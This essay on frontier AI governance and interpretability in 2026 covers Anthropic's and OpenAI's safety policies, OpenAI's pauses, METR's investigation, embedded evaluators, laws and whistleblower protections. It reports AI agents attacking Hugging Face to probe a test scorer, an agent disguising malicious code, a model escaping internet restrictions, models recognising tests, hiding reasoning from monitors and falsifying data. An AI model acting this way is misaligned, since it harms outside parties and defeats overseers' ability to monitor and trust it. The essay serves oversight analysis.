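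People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. An employee giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The employee concedes that readers could easily have thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

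### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will also delay until its own protections are at least as good. This second condition is hard to meet. If there were three such competitors and each independently had a 70% chance of meeting the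 standard, all three would meet it only 34% of the time.

Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to launch is greatest. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on development and deployment plans. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information outsiders would need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

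The company revised the policy four times in the five months after February. In July it stopped promising unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, because some of the information was highly sensitive. The board must approve any revision after consulting the trust, but no regulator or other outsider can prevent a change.

### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

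OpenAI's policy also lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor lacks comparable ones. Critics objected to this clause, Fortune (2025) reports, and it does let a careless company lower the standard for a more careful one. But OpenAI's main posts about Astra in August and September 2026 do not mention any such adjustment.

Those posts describe OpenAI slowing down instead. After learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

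On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra, a separate model, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

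By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued. The large run, which was for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

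OpenAI did have new evidence by then. It had built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. These results are reassuring, though OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough.

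The pauses are the best evidence that a company's own rules can hold under pressure. OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, although its written commitment to halt development applied to models that were. It is less clear how much the rule contributed, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing loss of control and might have paused without any threshold. According to *Path to Astra*, the attack prompted the two-week training pause, and OpenAI needed the time to secure its systems.

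The pauses are also evidence against the claim that a company cannot slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed its own safeguards. Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. But the pauses lasted weeks, and a company might accept a delay of that length yet refuse one that would make it miss a whole generation of models.

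After another model got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop. This solves the technical problem of stopping a model, but a person still has to give the command, and so far that has always been someone at OpenAI.

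### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about what they could and could not check.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. The investigators noted gaps in the data in their first two reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill the gaps. By the end they had collected about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoken with nine researchers. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This differed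 from the early press accounts, so the extra access improved the public's understanding of the attack.

The agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated the attack, and whether its planned remedies would help. The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail but could say very little about why OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue in June, which matters more when choosing between interpretability research and governance reform.

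OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the model behind about 95% of the agents. METR was allowed to say whether a redaction mattered, and it says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. That statement protects readers against a misleading summary, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

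Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies from Sol but isn't confident that it would have detected them. A good interpretability tool could help outsiders check the model they use as an assistant.

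According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, investigators could interview staff and got most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and the origins of its behaviour in training were out of scope.

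METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Many evaluators probably feel the same pressure, and refusing payment doesn't remove it, because they still need companies to invite them.

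### Evaluators with employee-level access

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with about the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this would be better than testing a finished model shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack took place during internal testing, so a check of the final model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to do embedded evaluations itself, but the argument is sound.

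The companies were soon bargaining over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators progressed within days.

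Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval of whole reports. The companies have a legitimate concern, since an evaluator could take secrets to a rival. But another of Reuters' sources pointed out that those secrets can overlap with the information that shows how dangerous a model is.

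Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it could still lose business by writing a harsh report about a partner.

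METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says the team has six people and doubts that they can audit a frontier developer, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents.

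OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He hopes this is a first phase rather than a retreat. So by late November, Anthropic had begun to keep its pledge and OpenAI had partly kept its own.

Access alone doesn't give an evaluator influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry no weight in decisions about development. A company could give the findings weight without giving evaluators a veto, for example by promising not to launch until its chief executive had published an answer to each of their objections. Such a promise would delay a launch only briefly if the answers were good, and it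 would make ignoring the evaluators embarrassing.

### What the law requires

Laws can bind companies that would prefer not to cooperate. The table compares the main measures as they stood in December 2026.

| Measure | Main duties for large developers | Starting date | Maximum penalty | Can an outsider stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The law gives no agency this power |
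| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The law gives no agency this power |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
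| White House Accord | Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | None | No, because the accord is voluntary |

The two state laws mostly make companies disclose their safety practices and follow them. They don't require developers to get permission before launching a model. The version New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would have made a change like Anthropic's more visible but wouldn't have prevented it.

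SB 53 also may not cover everything a company has promised. Anthropic says it handles requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents, because its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't meant to satisfy every law. OpenAI likewise says its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond current law. If a company leaves its most demanding promises out of its compliance document, a regulator will find them harder to enforce.

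The American penalties are small, too. A $1 million fine is two and a half times the value of the computing credit METR used in its six-day investigation. The fine alone won't deter a company that expects to lose $50 million by postponing a launch, though the fear of publicity or a lawsuit might. The European rules allow a fine of $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

The EU also has stronger powers to investigate. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. Its investigators don't need an invitation, so they have less reason than METR to worry that a company won't invite them back. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. But it doesn't approve models before release, and its power to restrict them applies to the European market.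 Withdrawing a product would have done nothing about the July attack, which came from an internal test.

Two California bills proposed ways to organize outside auditing. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. A developer that lost its certification would have lost that protection but could still have launched its AI systems. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. These measures could help people spot unreliable auditors, but registering an auditor doesn't oblige a developer to follow the auditor's advice.

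California's lawsuit against OpenAI may lead to a court order requiring the company to change its conduct. But lawsuits are usually too slow to settle a dispute the week before a launch, and someone has to know about the danger to sue.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Outsiders often learn of a danger only because an employee tells them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

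Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, and an embedded evaluator relies on staff to say which records to look at. Employee-level access is much less useful if employees think that talking to the evaluator could get them fired.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who used it on the investigation. But these protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a danger might not qualify.

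The state law also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Reports to a private evaluator such as METR aren't covered. Lawmakers wrote the list before companies had embedded evaluators, and adding them would be a simple reform that could make their existing access more useful. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

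Anthropic promises more in some respects. Staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the board gets a quarterly summary. The company also says it will protect those who report from retaliation and will not impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These are good rules, but Anthropic can change them with its board's approval, and employees deciding whether to speak need protection that will last.

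### Expertise and capture

Sceptics argue that outside bodies know too little to judge frontier models and may come to serve the companies they oversee. METR's experience supports both concerns. Its investigators were among the most qualified people available, yet they relied on OpenAI to share the evidence voluntarily and needed its model to read it. Funding is another problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that outside evaluation needs a viable business model, and the richest potential customers are the companies under evaluation.

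Outsiders don't have to understand a model as well as its developer does to check claims about its safety, which weakens the objection about expertise. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. If a company claims that its monitoring covers every training run, an auditor can check 50 runs chosen at random. If the monitoring misses one run in ten, the auditor will find at least one gap more than 99% of the time. A company's own experts also miss things, as OpenAI's incident leaders did with the agents' message board. Outsiders with enough data reconstructed much of what happened on it.

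Capture of evaluators is harder to prevent. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company and, in its scaling policy, that reviewers should have no close personal relationships with its staff. Those rules don't address evaluators' fear of losing access, which a law could reduce by giving them a right of access. Lawmakers could also have a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a charge on all large developers, so that no company could punish a harsh report by hiring someone else.

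A regulator can be captured too, by industry lobbying or by a government that wants its companies to beat their competitors. But the alternative is to rely on employees, who usually have more to lose by objecting to a launch. Safety staff may own shares, and they answer to the executives whose decisions they question. An outside evaluator who is somewhat too polite can still notice a problem that an employee is afraid to mention.

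The need for expertise and independence also depends on the task. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, or paused when it said it would, requires honesty and access to records more than a deep understanding of AI. Anthropic already plans a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether it followed its own procedures. But a company can pass such a review by promising very little, so someone outside the company also has to judge whether the promises are strong enough, which does require expertise.

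## What will be scarce next: signals, money, people or time?

In both harmful OpenAI incidents, involving GPT-4o and Hugging Face, somebody at the company had noticed something wrong beforehand. If newer models reveal less about what they are doing, companies will have fewer such warnings, and remedies chosen to fit past failures may be the wrong ones. The best use of effort also depends on what is in short supply. More money won't help much if there is nobody to hire, nor will a good law that takes effect too late.

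### Tests that a model recognizes

Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six settings designed to reveal deception or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's figure at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often Astra showed awareness of being tested and how little time Apollo had to test it.

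Suppose a model recognizes tests at random and behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes one. If it recognizes 27.7% of them, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.4 times the measured rate. If it recognizes 50.6%, the true rate is about twice the measured rate, which testers could allow for. But recognition probably isn't random, because the scenarios with the strongest incentive to misbehave may also be the most contrived. If the model recognized 95% of those, its true rate of misbehaviour in them would be 20 times the measured rate.

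Apollo's figures also count only the cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test. A later model could recognize just as many tests but score lower because it wrote less.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the scope of the task in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and was sometimes right. The institute notes that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets aren't real, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. Awareness can therefore both lower the detection rate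 and raise the false-alarm rate. An executive who wants to launch a model can also cite evaluation awareness as a respectable reason to dismiss a bad result.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI tests monitorability by asking a second model, the monitor, about the first model's behavior, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, or d(1 − f) in the earlier notation. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

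Astra mostly scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, both when the monitor read only the model's written reasoning and when it saw everything. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and the gap narrows when Astra writes at length. Astra also needs less written reasoning to complete tasks. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the tasks it can do without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer.

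OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model, cautions that its findings on monitoring come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors. That caveat is fair for deliberate evasion, but it doesn't explain the decline in the ordinary monitorability tests, where the model received no such instruction.

When the monitor saw only the models' actions, Astra scored higher than Sol. OpenAI's reviewers found that part of this improvement came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, but in two tests Astra's final answers did disclose more about what had influenced them. Actions are often enough to reveal a highly destructive model, but they are much less useful for catching one that deliberately does poor work, because this looks like an honest failure.

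OpenAI released Astra partly because it seemed better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That comparison depends on how reliably the monitor catches each model's misbehaviour. If it caught 80% of Sol's and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models behaved equally badly. A gap in detection that large seems unlikely, especially if the flags were based mainly on actions, but a company whose monitors are weakening can't assume that fewer flags mean less misbehaviour.

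Investigators need written reasoning as well. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading it was one of the only ways to piece together the Hugging Face attack. He and others were responding to reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture doesn't explain why Astra has more control over its written reasoning. Even so, Forkast reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October, and another researcher, Marcus Williams, have publicly expressed concern about the decline.

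This is good evidence for investing in interpretability. OpenAI says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning, and it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to degrade further. In the earlier model, if detection at the first company fell from 80% to 40%, raising the response rate by one point would be worth twice as much as raising the detection rate by one point, instead of four times as much.

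Companies' design and training choices can affect how readable their models are. OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't say where that limit is. Publishing a number would make this a real pre-commitment and might preserve a useful signal while researchers look for a replacement.

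### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Her sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for their monitors. Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

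Supporters of interpretability research and supporters of governance reform can therefore cite the same report. Companies need better ways to detect danger if models conceal their reasoning, but better detection will not be enough if executives put profit first.

The evidence is hard to weigh because Mills relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, and readers can't check which of them saw the concealment themselves. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common these views are. The claim about hidden reasoning fits OpenAI's published measurements of Astra, although those concern a released model and mostly show it writing less. The claim about executives resembles the story of the ignored e-mails, which also depends on anonymous employees.

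OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to the specific charge that they would put profit first.

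Marks, a critic who spoke under his own name, described senior staff differently. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If executives are out of touch, a convincing demonstration of danger might change their minds. If they are already frightened and feel unable to stop alone, they need rules that also bind their rivals. Some executives may fit each description, but it would help to know which is more common before choosing a remedy.

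Mills also reports a debate about keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. This would make some governance reforms less useful, because a veto over public launches can't stop a model the company never intends to launch. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this. Stop authority would have to cover training and internal use as well.

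### Money is growing faster than staff

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) shows how quickly philanthropic funding has grown. The organization, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

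The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives rough figures for 11 grantmakers. The nine with figures for both years total about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin also puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as AI safety.

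Neither source separates interpretability from governance. Among the funders, Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most clearly supports stop authority. His priorities include liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. By the bulletin's estimate, his fund will give about $30 million in 2026, less than 2% of the nine funders' total. That percentage isn't governance's share of the money, because other funders support policy work too.

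The bulletin suggests that people who can judge grant proposals are in short supply. The 11 funders together have about 109 staff working on AI safety. At Coefficient Giving, each of these staff is responsible for about $14 million of expected spending, and the OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million.

The number of people doing the work has grown more slowly than the money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical AI safety, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The 2025 estimates use updated data, so some of the growth may come from better counting. A trend fitted to the updated data shows technical staff growing by 21% a year. Interpretability is among the three largest technical categories.

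If that growth continued, technical staff would have increased by about a fifth in the year when expected funding more than tripled. The comparison is loose, because developers pay many of these researchers and some of the new money will buy computing power. Still, it suggests that outside organizations will have more trouble finding experienced people than finding money.

The staffing figures can't show which field is more neglected. "Non-technical" isn't the same as governance, and a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed to a huge social-science literature on AI governance. Far more than 500 people may therefore work on governance in some form, though few of them are likely to have the skills to audit a frontier developer.

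### What the companies study

Safety research at five AI companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from these companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from an AI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

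The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise when people use AI, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they found 67 such papers from the companies, about 4% of their research on generative AI, and 217 from the universities, about 6%. These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. Only six corporate papers dealt with behaviours such as sycophancy, persuasion and addiction. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o soon afterwards. Another seven corporate papers dealt with disclosure, auditing and evaluation standards, which are among the most relevant subjects for external accountability.

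The count is incomplete. Its keyword search misses papers that use other words, and it excludes system cards, where developers describe many of their tests. A company may also study a problem without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues think the companies with the best data on real use have the least reason to publish what they find. They recommend giving outside researchers access to records of how deployed systems behave, with protection from liability for companies that share them. This governance reform would mainly improve detection.

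### Cheaper research that still needs checking

AI models such as *AuditBench*'s investigator can already do some safety research, which should make technical work cheaper. In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that progress in these areas will keep pace with pretraining.

The savings depend on how much checking the work needs. Suppose a study costs $100,000, with $80,000 for the research and $20,000 for checking it. If AI cuts the cost of the research by 90%, the total falls to $28,000. If reviewers then have to spend twice as long checking because they trust the AI less than they would a colleague, the total is $48,000.

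There is some reason to distrust automated safety research. When Apollo gave the models a simulated research task on AI welfare, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in only 17 of 10,000, a rate most researchers could accept if the model behaved just as well when it didn't suspect a test. The AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra, but it tested a narrow range of behaviour. OpenAI notes that a model that did subtly poor safety research could be hard to catch from its actions alone. Cheap automated research therefore depends on monitoring more than the model's actions, which is getting harder.

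Automation will probably do less for governance. AI can help auditors read records, as it did for METR, but it can't cast a legislator's vote or make a court hear a case sooner. Lower costs are a reason to fund more technical research now. But if that research succeeds and companies detect most dangers, the next dollar will do more good if it's spent on the response to those dangers.

### Two years for a method, two years for a law

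Changes can take weeks or years. The table compares how long a few recent ones took, counting from the event or proposal that led to each.

| Change | Starting point | In use or in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic | Amodei's pledge, September 2026 | METR's team begins to receive access, October 2026 | About one month |
| OpenAI's monitoring of all Astra's work with tools | OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | September 2026 | About six weeks |
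| Using internal features to flag suspicious training transcripts at Anthropic | Extraction of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Training of Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | Under two years |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction of the bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | Under two years |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction of an earlier, broader bill, February 2024 | January 2026 | Almost two years |
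| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Enforcement begins, August 2026 | Over five years |

Anthropic took about as long to turn a research result into a training tool as California and New York took to pass their laws and bring them into force, so the usual picture of quick research and slow government is too simple. The two fastest changes, one technical and one in governance, happened when a company used something that already existed and didn't need anyone else's permission.

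These examples are all successes, so they make both routes look more reliable than they are. California's governor vetoed the earlier bill, and legislators had to start again. Sparse autoencoders took years of work and have so far disappointed many researchers who hoped to rely on them. A law may also do little when it first takes effect. The EU's rules applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and regulators need time to hire people who understand the subject.

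If Pachocki is right that AI could speed up pretraining as early as 2027, a method or bill started today will probably arrive too late for the first of the resulting models. Companies would have to manage those models with existing tools and laws, so quick changes to how they use both deserve priority. Some politicians are impatient too. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, IBTimes UK reports.

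Longer projects are still worth starting, because the danger will not end with the next model. But a legislature can't wait for interpretability to mature and then spend two years writing a law. It could instead require developers to show that they can detect serious misbehaviour but let them choose the method, because a law that required them to monitor written reasoning might be obsolete before it took effect.

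### The answer depends on who is asking

The leading developers already fund interpretability teams and have commercial reasons to do so, since a model that engineers understand is easier to fix. They have much less reason to pay for an evaluator who might embarrass them or a lawyer for an employee who reports them, so a donor's money is more likely to make a difference there, although interpretability researchers outside the companies need donors too. Money can't buy stop authority directly, and American tax law largely prevents private foundations from paying for lobbying on particular bills. Because experienced people are so scarce, training new ones may also do more good than another large grant to an organization that can't fill its vacancies.

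A developer, by contrast, can change its own rules immediately. It could give a safety officer a veto next week or extend an existing monitor to more of its work, without waiting for a scientific discovery. It should usually start with such changes, because they cost little and make any later discovery more valuable. It should also keep funding interpretability research, because it has access to its own unreleased models and few outsiders do. Only the developer can decide not to train a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to read.

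Legislatures and many others can fund research, but only a legislature can give auditors a legal right of access or outlaw retaliation against whistleblowers. Legislators should therefore put most of their own effort into governance, even if interpretability would be the better investment for society as a whole.

For an individual researcher, skills may matter more than which field is more important in general. Suppose an interpretability specialist could complete five useful projects in the next two years. If she switched to policy, she would spend most of that time learning how legislation works and meeting the people involved, and might complete one. Switching would make sense only if the policy project were worth more than five times as much as one of her usual projects. The same reasoning applies to a lawyer considering retraining as an engineer. A student who hasn't specialized has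 less to lose and can give more weight to which field needs people.

Technical researchers can also contribute to governance without changing profession. The METR team inside Anthropic, for example, has to understand a frontier developer's safety evidence well enough to challenge it, and an interpretability researcher who joined a team like that would still use most of what she knows.
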